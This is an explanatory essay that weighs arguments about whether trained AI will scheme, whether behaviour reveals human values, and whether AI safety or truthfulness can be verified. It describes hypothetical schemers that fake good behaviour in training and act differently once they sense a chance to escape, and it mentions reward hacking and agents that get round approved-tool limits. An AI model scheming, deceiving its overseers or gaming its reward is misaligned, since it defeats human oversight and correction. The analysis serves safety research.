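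They go on to estimate the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify an estimate that low. They also need evidence that training works against schemers, and their case for this is brief. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape.

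Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI would have a "goal slot", a separate component holding a goal that the rest of the system serves. They quote Beren Millidge, who writes that such flexibility takes a lot of resources and that this is "a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem". The theorem doesn't imply this, because it doesn't account for resource use. Citing it is also inconsistent with their own argument, since the theorem depends on equal weights, which they reject for goals. Their better evidence is that, in practice, networks trained as a whole for one task usually beat networks assembled from reusable parts.

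### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, defended a corrected count in the comments on the essay. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions have more such settings than complicated ones. If we count settings or programs instead of functions, we no longer predict that networks fail to generalise.

The earlier toy programming language, with its 4-bit named rules and 9-bit lists of labels, shows why. Suppose every string of 9 bits is equally likely, and the computer ignores any bits it doesn't need. Then 32 strings encode "first bit", because the last five bits can be anything, while only one encodes each list. Forty strings fit the five labels, 32 for "first bit" and 8 for lists. Drawing one of these strings at random gives the same 90 percent accuracy as weighting programs by length, while drawing one of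 the eight functions that fit gives 50 percent. The results differ because the first method gives equal weight to each string and the second to each function.

In the same discussion, a commenter derives Solomonoff's weights in this way. One of the essay's authors replies that there is no reason to expect arguments about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the networks they tested tended to compute simple functions when given random weights. This result does not show that networks also favour simple goals.

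A commenter on the related post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that Hubinger and others associated with counting arguments never meant to count functions. If so, the addition example refutes a version of the argument they don't hold, although it seems to apply to Carlsmith's wording about a wide range of goals.

### What the corrected count predicts about goals

Addition is probably the simplest function that fits the 992 sums, so a learner that prefers simple functions finds it. The same preference may not lead to the right goal. According to a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, every goal fits the training data if the schemer is capable enough, because giving the right answers serves any goal. Training then rules out no goals, so the simplest goal that fits is the simplest of all possible goals, and we have no reason to think it is the one we want.

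We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose an AI consists of a planner followed by random bits that specify its goal, and the intended goal takes h bits. The chance of getting it is 2^(−h), or about one in a million if h is 20. Suppose also that every other goal leads to scheming, and that scheming takes s extra bits of machinery, for instance to recognise when training is over. The odds of a schemer against a non-schemer are then about

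2^(h − s) to 1.

The odds are a million to one in favour of a schemer if s is 0, and a thousand to one against if s is 30. The number of possible goals no longer matters, because their weights add up to at most 1 however many there are. The odds now depend on how two lengths compare, and nobody has measured either one.

The same commenter would set s close to zero. If we are discussing a powerful AI, we have already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the difficulty of acquiring those abilities no longer counts against scheming. The commenter grants that deception needs more computation than honesty, since the AI must track both the truth and its story, but suspects that this makes little difference. A reviewer of the essay gives this extra computation more weight, because real networks have limited time to compute each answer.

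The value of h is just as uncertain, because program length depends on the language. A network trained on human writing has probably learned some concept of helpfulness, and a short pointer to that concept might specify the goal. But the network has learned thousands of other concepts, and the pointers to those may be just as short.

The reviewer cites an experiment in which an agent was trained to fetch a coin in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. As the pessimists would expect, training produced the wrong goal when the data didn't separate it from the right one. But a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted the corrected data, and the agent learned none of them.

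This is better evidence than any count, though it comes from an agent that was incapable of scheming. The agent's mistaken goal affected its behavior once the coin moved, so training could correct it. The commenter's argument is about an AI that would have gone for the coin in every training episode while having a different goal. The commenter agrees that counting provides negligible evidence of danger if such an AI is ruled out for other reasons.

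### The space of possible minds

Gyges compares all these arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because almost none of the possible sequences work. But evolution keeps what works at each step, and working proteins resemble one another. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96 percent alike. Gyges thinks the no free lunch theorems are correct but mislead people in the same way.

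The comparison with protein evolution is a fair objection to treating training as a random draw, but it is weaker against the claim that all goals fit the training data. Natural selection removes a faulty protein because the fault affects survival, but training can't remove a goal that has no effect on behaviour during training. Gyges also argues that an AI trained on so much human writing would be hard to build without human values. Training on that writing makes it likely that the AI will know what people value, but a successful schemer would need to know this too.

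Gyges's main target is Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that any claim about all the minds a trillion bits could specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Gyges reports that defenders say this argument was meant to show only what is possible. It supports the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If even one sufficiently intelligent machine could be unkind, then it is false that such machines must be kind, and showing this requires no prior over minds.

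Gyges replies that Yudkowsky and his followers also make a much stronger claim. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". That is a claim about probability, and the size of the space of possible minds can't support it. Yudkowsky made a similar point about possible worlds when arguing against Chollet. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book supports its thesis with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence.

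*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, objects that "random" means nothing until someone describes how the sampling works. A commenter responds by specifying the space as all the possible weights of an enormous transformer. The commenter argues that a few of these settings would produce a superintelligence, that almost none of those would be friendly, and that making friendly ones likely would require adding a lot of very specific information.

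The post's author accepts this as a reasonable starting point but answers that almost none of the DNA sequences that would build something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to make legs common. Training also adds specific information, which is how a network that starts with random weights can learn to add four-digit numbers. The commenter largely agrees that "almost all the work" lies in the details of training, and offers some illustrative numbers. A superintelligent network with random weights has practically no chance of being friendly, one built from a model trained on human data has perhaps a 20 percent chance, and further training might raise that to 50 percent.

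## The theorem that behaviour alone does not reveal human values

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's goals if a schemer with almost any goal would behave the same way. Human behaviour is ambiguous too, because people make mistakes. Someone who smokes may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing.

This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function, a score for how much people want each outcome, from their behaviour. Copying people would be simpler, but a machine with an accurate reward function could pursue what they want in new situations, and perhaps more skilfully than they do.

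Most methods of this kind assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But many human errors are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that if a machine assumes nothing about how rational people are, it cannot use their behaviour to rule out any reward function as a description of what they want.

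### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a planner p and a reward R. The reward is what the person wants. The planner turns any reward into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy π lists what they would do in every situation, and a pair fits that policy if p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman is offered cake and takes it. She either wants it or dislikes it. A planner specifies whether she would take the cake in each case, so there are four possible planners.

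| Planner | If she wants cake | If she dislikes cake |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | takes it | leaves it |
| Chooses badly | leaves it | takes it |
| Habit of taking | takes it | takes it |
| Habit of leaving | leaves it | leaves it |

Four of the eight combinations fit what she did. She may want the cake and choose well, dislike it and choose badly, or take it out of habit, whether she wants it or dislikes it. The four are evenly split between wanting the cake and disliking it.

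The first theorem is that, for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

If we also give every planner equal weight, we get a close relative of Wolpert's result. With N possible policies and r possible rewards, there are N^r planners, and for each reward exactly N^(r−1) of them produce the observed policy, so observing her behaviour doesn't change the probability of any reward. But the theorem doesn't depend on equal weights or any prior over worlds, because it only establishes that a fitting planner exists.

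More data would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Wolpert's learner, by contrast, hasn't seen the labels of some inputs. If the woman would also pay five dollars for the cake, that choice would still fit a planner that chooses badly, provided she dislikes cake more than she enjoys losing money.

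An AI that had to act on this evidence could do great harm. Suppose it must decide whether to serve her cake, and the right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If it serves cake with probability q, its expected loss compared with the right decision is 2(1 − q) if she wants cake and 2q if she doesn't. If it tosses a coin, both losses are 1, half the maximum, and any other q makes one of them larger. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever an AI does, its loss is at least half the maximum under some reward function.

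### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Ordinary prediction escapes the no free lunch theorem if the true rule is short and the learner prefers short rules. One might expect the same preference to eliminate the strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, which would make their result stronger than the ordinary theorem. They construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

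- The planner follows the policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy says and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy says and 0 for anything else.

None of these rewards refers to cake, health or friends, yet all three pairs are nearly as short as possible. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of that program and a few fixed instructions. Suppose the program takes a million bits, the code for running a planner takes 50, and the extra instructions take 100. Every fitting pair then takes at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate ones take about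 1,000,100, so they are at most 150 bits longer than the shortest fitting pair.

The intended pair is what people would consider a reasonable account of someone's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably longer than a degenerate one. It has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people more about chocolate than about wine. It also depends on judgements that can't be inferred from behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, and people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. If the intended pair were 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, weighting pairs by 2^(−length) would make the degenerate one about 10³⁰¹ times as probable.

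They do prove that the intended pair has a mirror image whose description is about as long. Reversing both the planner and the reward turns a person who wants friends and is fairly good at making them into one who hates having friends and is bad at avoiding them. The behaviour is identical, and the description changes by only two minus signs. Even a small difference in length can matter, though. If the minus signs add 20 bits, the original is about a million times as probable as its opposite. If "find the lowest" is as short as "find the highest" in the chosen language, and a reward is as short as its negative, the two are equally probable.

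Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. The first degenerate pair still counts as simple if running time is included along with length, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. But according to an editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the penalties that engineers use to keep trained models simple.

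### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher known for his forecasts, replied that simplicity might be enough. He thinks the argument applies equally to physics, where scientists explain events by laws and initial conditions. One degenerate explanation starts from an empty void and has a single law, "and then these events happen". Another treats the entire history as an initial condition and has laws that do nothing. Both are barely longer than the shortest program for the history, because each can contain that program. Yet most people would not conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

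His main objection is that the intended pair may itself be the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair plus extra instructions, so they would be slightly longer. The objection fails if a shorter program produces the same behaviour, but evidence that the intended pair is complicated doesn't show that one exists, because human behaviour is complicated too.

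Armstrong answered that a degenerate split of physics still predicts every event, whereas an AI that serves people has to identify the reward and act on it. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction, saying that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict what they will do. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the right split, since they use laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions.

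Armstrong also compared the pairs to compressed files. The intended pair yields both the policy and a detailed record of the person's biases, so it should be longer than a file that yields only the policy, unless some simple method can derive the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a method. Kokotajlo thought this argument assumed the point in dispute, because if the intended pair is the shortest program for the policy, the record of biases adds little length.

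Kokotajlo is right that the paper proves the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, while the claim that the intended pair is not remains a conjecture. But his alternative would require human behaviour to come from something like a planner pursuing a reward, which he himself doubts. He expects the simplest account of a brain to have many parts, so people would have to debate which parts an AI should respect as values and which it should try to improve on. He too suspects that simplicity will be insufficient.

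### Adding assumptions about what people want

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the machine explicit normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

*Reward learning summary* suggests favouring planners that would usually score well on a randomly chosen reward function. In the cake example, this mild assumption about competence is enough to make the woman's behaviour informative. Choosing well scores 1 on average, choosing badly scores −1, and both habits score 0. If wanting and disliking cake start out equally likely and each planner's weight is e^score, her action makes it 73 percent likely that she wants cake. With weights of e^(3 × score), it is 95 percent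 likely.

It is less clear how many assumptions a real system would need. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter suggested that a few obvious facts might be enough. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich and had not stabbed himself, which seemed sufficient reason to reject every reward under which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that particular rewards are easy to reject, but many wrong rewards that are simpler than the right one would remain, and ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand. The commenter answered that each test rules out a large share of the harmful candidates at once. That seems right, but he had only a rough sketch of a complete set of tests.

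*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people want many things only as a means to other things they want, which makes their values easier to learn. If someone gets a flu vaccination, and we assume that nobody wants injections for their own sake, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu. We can then predict her attitude to other health threats that she has never mentioned. This inference still needs a normative assumption, because it relies on her choosing sensibly.

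A machine could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Different steps lead to the same call, but reading them in a brain would still require knowing which signals represent cards, money or Bob.

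### What behaviour reveals once the planner is known

Other researchers assume a planner and ask which features of the reward they can then recover. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for several common assumptions. Surprisingly, choices can reveal more if they are noisy. A perfectly rational person who prefers cake takes it every time, so we learn only that she prefers it. A common model of noisy choice has her take it with probability

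e^(βu) ÷ (1 + e^(βu)),

where u is how much more she values taking it than leaving it, and β is how reliably she chooses well. If she takes cake 73 percent of the time and β is 1, then u is about 1. But the same choices fit a u of 10 with a β of 0.1. They also fit a u of −1 with a β of −1, which describes someone who dislikes cake and tends to choose badly. The noise reveals the strength of her preference only to an observer who already knows β.

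Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when we know the planner. Suppose we add 5 points to a person's reward each time she enters the kitchen and subtract 5 each time she leaves, with no discounting of future rewards. The changes cancel over every round trip, so they don't alter her best course of action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines a reward only up to adjustments of this kind.

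Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the standard planners, the ambiguity is harmless if the AI uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. This isn't guaranteed in a new environment. Suppose a raffle gives either cake or fruit with equal probability, and people decide whether to enter based only on the average value of the prizes. An average of 1 is consistent with cake being worth 2 and fruit 0, or with cake being worth −8 and fruit 10. Either set of values works for an AI that enters raffles for people, but an AI that orders their desserts needs to know whether they prefer cake or fruit.

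Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong planner can lead to a badly wrong reward. Suppose someone is indifferent between a treat today, worth 1, and a health benefit in 30 years. The benefit is worth about 1.4 if she values each year at 99 percent of the one before, but about 4.7 if she values it at 95 percent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that assuming perfectly optimal choice leaves essentially no room for error in the model of behaviour.

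Observing people in varied settings can help infer their values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned from a suitable set of environments can transfer to new ones even if the reward isn't fully identified. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that separating people's own interests from their concern for others requires observing them in several groups. Both results assume that the kind of planner is known. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies however varied the settings are.

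An agent's behaviour can leave its beliefs ambiguous, as well as its wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that chooses treatments to maximise a known score. They describe two internal models that agree about everything observed so far but disagree about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model gives the two treatments average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Observers who know the AI's goal and past decisions still can't tell which treatment it would choose for these patients.

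People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if we assume only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, we can infer the best option but not how much better it is. If we assume instead that the person's choices settle into a known form of noisy rationality, we can infer relative values too.

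Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users whose experience of outcomes is distorted. Suppose half of a restaurant's meals are good, but a customer remembers 40 percent of the bad ones as good. To her, 70 percent seem good, so her choices have the same pattern as those of an unbiased customer at a restaurant where 70 percent are good. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which customer is biased.

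Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making a favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while one with strong enough confirmation bias discounts the failures and returns to it. The test can't detect someone whose only bias is remembering some good meals as bad, because they perceive the forced failures correctly. The test works in some cases because Biechy and colleagues assume that users update their beliefs rationally apart from one specified distortion.

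### Text and stated preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers everything a person would do, including what they would say. Language models therefore don't avoid the problem by learning from what people write as well as from what they do. When someone says she would exercise more if she were more rational, a machine still has to infer whether she means it, is mistaken about herself or is trying to impress someone.

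*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same personal archive but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the archive must fail at least half the time in one of these worlds, however long the archive is.

Unlike a bare record of choices, text contains a vast number of human judgements about what people want and when they are making a mistake. A novel may say that a woman ate the cake out of politeness and regretted it. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn regularities in how people explain one another. Armstrong accepts that the intended split of behaviour into planner and reward is simple for anyone who already has a human understanding of minds. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, the text is on the observer's tape, and a program that can read it may need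 only a few more bits to specify a reasonable planner and reward.

The theorem doesn't rule out a language model learning what people value, but it shows that developers who rely on human explanations of behaviour are making the normative assumption that those explanations are roughly right. This assumption is much easier to supply than a hand-written list of values, though it doesn't settle whose explanations to trust when people disagree.

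Developers make another assumption when they train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the same formula for noisy choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preferences drift over time and that how options are displayed affects which one people pick. Systematic errors are harder to handle. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60 percent of the time. With β set to 1, the formula assigns the wrong answer a value 0.4 higher than the right one. But raters who want the truth and mistake confidence for knowledge could make the same choices. Developers could give the raters time to check the facts and then trust their revised choices. Trusting those choices would also be a normative assumption, but most raters would probably accept it.

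## Claims that no AI system can be guaranteed safe or truthful

Even if developers settle what people value, they still have to show that a system will act on those values in untested situations. Three recent papers argue that guaranteeing good behaviour or truthful answers in general is impossible or impractical. All three invoke "no free lunch", but their arguments rest mainly on other theorems, which often support weaker conclusions than the papers draw.

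### Majumdar on general competence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI by nine requirements, including breadth, transfer between tasks and respect for safety constraints. Whether an agent meets them depends on the family of tasks, the probability distribution over those tasks, the scoring method, and the budget of computing power and other resources. An agent has breadth, for example, if its probability of scoring well enough on a randomly drawn task is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

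Majumdar uses the no free lunch theorem to argue against the idea that AGI is the capacity to learn any task from data. He correctly states the theorem as a uniform average over target functions, and infers that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks. The theorem shows that no learner beats chance under every distribution, because one of those distributions is uniform. But we could call a learner general if it succeeds under a wide range of distributions, which is the standard Yudkowsky used to rank methods of predicting coin flips.

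Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task. Majumdar concludes that no claim of AGI can rest on beating a fixed score under every distribution. That doesn't follow, because some systems do meet this demanding standard. A calculator that correctly adds any two ten-digit numbers has a perfect score on its worst sum, and therefore under every distribution over such sums.

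### How small a "small" shift is

Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy competence. The proof starts with a single task on which the agent fails. We draw that task with probability η and otherwise draw from the old distribution. The new distribution then differs from the old one by at most η in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two assign to the same set of tasks. Under the new distribution, the agent fails with probability at least η. Majumdar uses the term "cliff set" for a group of failing tasks that such small shifts can reach.

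But the theorem requires η to be larger than δ, the share of failures already tolerated. If the tolerance is 5 percent, the proof needs a shift of more than 5 percent. The definition of the distance even gives a guarantee in the other direction:

failure rate after the shift ≤ failure rate before + η.

An agent that fails on 1 percent of tasks stays within a 5 percent tolerance under every shift of up to 4 percentage points. An arbitrarily small shift can disqualify an agent only if its failure rate is already at the tolerance.

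Whether a shift is small enough to ignore depends on the stakes. If we tolerate one catastrophic error in a million tasks, a shift of two in a million can be too much. Changes that sound modest can also be large by this measure. If all the tests were in English and half of the users write in Spanish, the distance is at least 50 percent. (Tiny changes to a single input, such as a few altered pixels, are a separate problem with its own theorems.)

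The paper's theorem on robustness contains a mistake. According to the theorem, an agent fails the robustness requirement if some alteration, such as rewording, noticeably lowers its score on any positive share of tasks. But the requirement allows some share of failures. If rewording noticeably lowers the score on 1 percent of tasks and the requirement allows 5 percent, the agent passes. The proof works only when the allowed share is zero.

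Majumdar similarly claims that no finite number of tests can settle whether an agent has enough breadth if we know nothing about the distribution of tasks. The proof compares the agent's performance under two distributions, one of which includes, with probability ε, a task the agent fails. The chance that n random tests all miss this task is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 5 percent, the chance that 100 tests all miss it is 0.6 percent, so testing easily distinguishes these two cases. Testing can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 4.999 percent from one of 5.001 percent, but few decisions depend on that difference.

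### Rice's theorem and proofs about one program

Majumdar's final result is that no algorithm can certify which agents qualify as AGI. Majumdar infers that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are "ill-posed" if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

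*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. It relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of harmful programs. To find out whether a program M finishes, we could write a new program that runs M and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when M finishes, so the detector would solve the halting problem.

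The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. For example, a short proof can show that a program that prints "no" and stops will never send an email. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build systems from parts they have proved safe, instead of checking arbitrary systems afterwards. One of their designs takes a neural network that always finishes running and adds a filter, which tests each output against a fixed standard and replaces any that fail with a default answer that passes. Every output then meets the standard, but somebody has to write a standard that captures what people want.

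Majumdar's use of Rice's theorem has another gap. The proof needs a program that might run forever, but the paper considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget, and a program that runs forever exceeds any time limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) examines agents in which a language model writes programs and a computer runs them. Without limits on resources, no algorithm can predict for all such agents whether they will run a dangerous program. But if an agent's running time, memory and stored values are all limited, and we can recognise dangerous programs, we can find out by simulating the agent until it stops or repeats itself.

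However, the simulation may take far too long. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem with limits is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about a network that always finishes. One could check it on every input, but there are more possible 300-bit inputs than atoms in the observable universe. For arbitrary large agents, computing time is therefore a serious obstacle to verification even when it is logically possible.

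Franco and Gershenson also prove that any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent will fail to approve some safe ones. Their example is an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it and would run a dangerous program if it had. A method that never approves an unsafe agent can't certify this one, so the agent never runs the program and does no harm. As in the textbook no free lunch theorem, the problem case is tailored to one method. Developers can work within this limit by deploying only agents they can certify, though they will reject some safe ones. A self-improving AI could do the same with its successors, so Majumdar's conclusion about self-improvement is too strong.

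Some of these results are useful to engineers. Companies often give an agent a list of approved tools. If one of the tools can run other programs, the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data, and the list no longer prevents much. Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so certifying each one doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a broader conclusion from the same mathematics, using the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system can be unpredictable in some respects and predictable in others. We can't foresee the results of every program that might run on a computer with no network connection, but we know that none of them will send an email. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent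 Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine is moral, contained or intelligent.

### False statements in an open world

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, treats them as failures of memory or generalisation. Developers can in principle correct failures of memory, in which a model contradicts its own training data. Xu considers failures of generalisation, in which a model extends the data wrongly to a new case, inevitable for a system in an open world, where tasks are unlimited and the future may not resemble the past.

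Xu cites Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem for the claim that, without an assumption about the test cases, nobody can call one learned rule better than another. That theorem is about search, and the claim is closer to Wolpert's 1996 theorem on learning, which relies on a uniform prior. Xu doesn't adopt such a prior, and even says that an open world can't be wholly unstable, because no agent could adapt to one that was. This leaves Hume's point that past experience can't guarantee a prediction. Xu illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day of its slaughter.

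The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that errors will happen. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow has no guarantee, but can be right every day of their life. A model that always answers will very probably make some mistakes over an unlimited range of tasks, but the argument doesn't show whether one statement in ten would be false or one in ten billion.

Bowen Xu, who wrote the open-world paper, reports a result about error rates by Suzuki and colleagues. They proved that with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of a hallucination can be arbitrarily close to zero for a given distribution of inputs. They were answering a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that for any language model there is some world in which it makes infinitely many errors. Bowen Xu also finds the 2024 proof unhelpful, and imagines a tester who rejects 2 as the answer to 1 + 1, trains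 the model to say 3, and then insists on 4. Bowen Xu accepts Suzuki's result for stable conditions but objects that real conditions change. This is a good reason to doubt a promised error rate, though how much the rate rises depends on how much conditions change.

A model could also avoid false answers by declining to answer. If it responds "I don't know" to every question it hasn't memorised, it never generalises wrongly. Xu uses this option to argue that many supposedly inevitable errors are avoidable, but rejects it as a cure for false generalisation, because a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. Xu thus gives a reason not to want such a cautious model, but concedes that a model can avoid false statements if it forgoes inferences like this one.

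A more useful model would decline only when it was unsure. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of being right on 900 questions and a 60 percent chance on another 100. If it answers them all, it makes about 49 false statements. If it declines the 100 doubtful ones, it makes about 9. Xu objects to a related proposal, a second model that detects false statements, because the detector would have to generalise too. But a detector that caught 80 percent of the 49 errors would leave only about 10. Neither method guarantees truthfulness, since confidence estimates and detectors can also fail in new conditions, but both can greatly reduce errors.

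### Nayebi's bounds on reaching agreement

Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) measures the difficulty of alignment by how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on what matters. A revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), considers N agents and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, any two agents' expected scores on each objective differ by at most ε.

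Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The logarithm comes from the precision required. Suppose two people each hold a private number between 0 and 1, and the objective depends on the sum. One of them has to send about ten binary digits for the other to know the sum to within one part in a thousand. Nayebi's proof uses constructed objectives of this kind. M unrelated sums require M times as many digits.

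Human values may take fewer bits to communicate, because they are related to one another. Someone who learns that you hate being burned can guess that you would also hate being scalded. Even without such shortcuts, the bound is modest for moderate numbers of objectives and agents. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, it is about 660,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, or 83 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical photograph.

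Nayebi's paper says that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" and calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle. The paper's bound supports this only if the number of objectives or agents is astronomically large, as when every possible state of the world needs its own objective. The paper doesn't cite Wolpert, and its theorems don't compare algorithms averaged uniformly over problems. It uses the phrase as a slogan meaning that more objectives require more communication. Nayebi adds that the principle "does not preclude lunch" and recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

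A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can change the evidence only by a limited factor and the agents first construct shared beliefs in a specified way. It is on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. This can be enormous, since a task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states. Nayebi also proves that ideal reasoners can always reach agreement, after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For agents with limited computing power, the paper calculates that two agents with one objective might need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement has to be so expensive.

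The paper also calls reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. In the theorem it cites for agents with limited computing power, agents that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling need, in the worst case, on the order of 1/ν samples to deal with a difference of size ν. Random checks can therefore miss rare states, but the theorem doesn't show that an AI will find and exploit them.

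Nayebi advises concentrating on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm. Suppose a hazard comes up in one conversation in a million. Testers would need about 3 million random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they know that it comes up only in a particular group that makes up one conversation in 10,000, it appears in 1 percent of that group, so about 300 conversations from the group are enough. This saving depends on testers being right about which group contains the hazard.

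One can also limit how long a guarantee lasts. Nayebi's follow-up, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent an attacker may have altered, whether it will stay safe forever. But a randomised algorithm can efficiently check safety over a fixed number of steps.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

A guarantee of safety always relies on assumptions about the world, such as which situations will come up or how long the system will run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers state these assumptions explicitly. It describes three components: a world model that describes how the system's environment behaves, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The verifier can also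 prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

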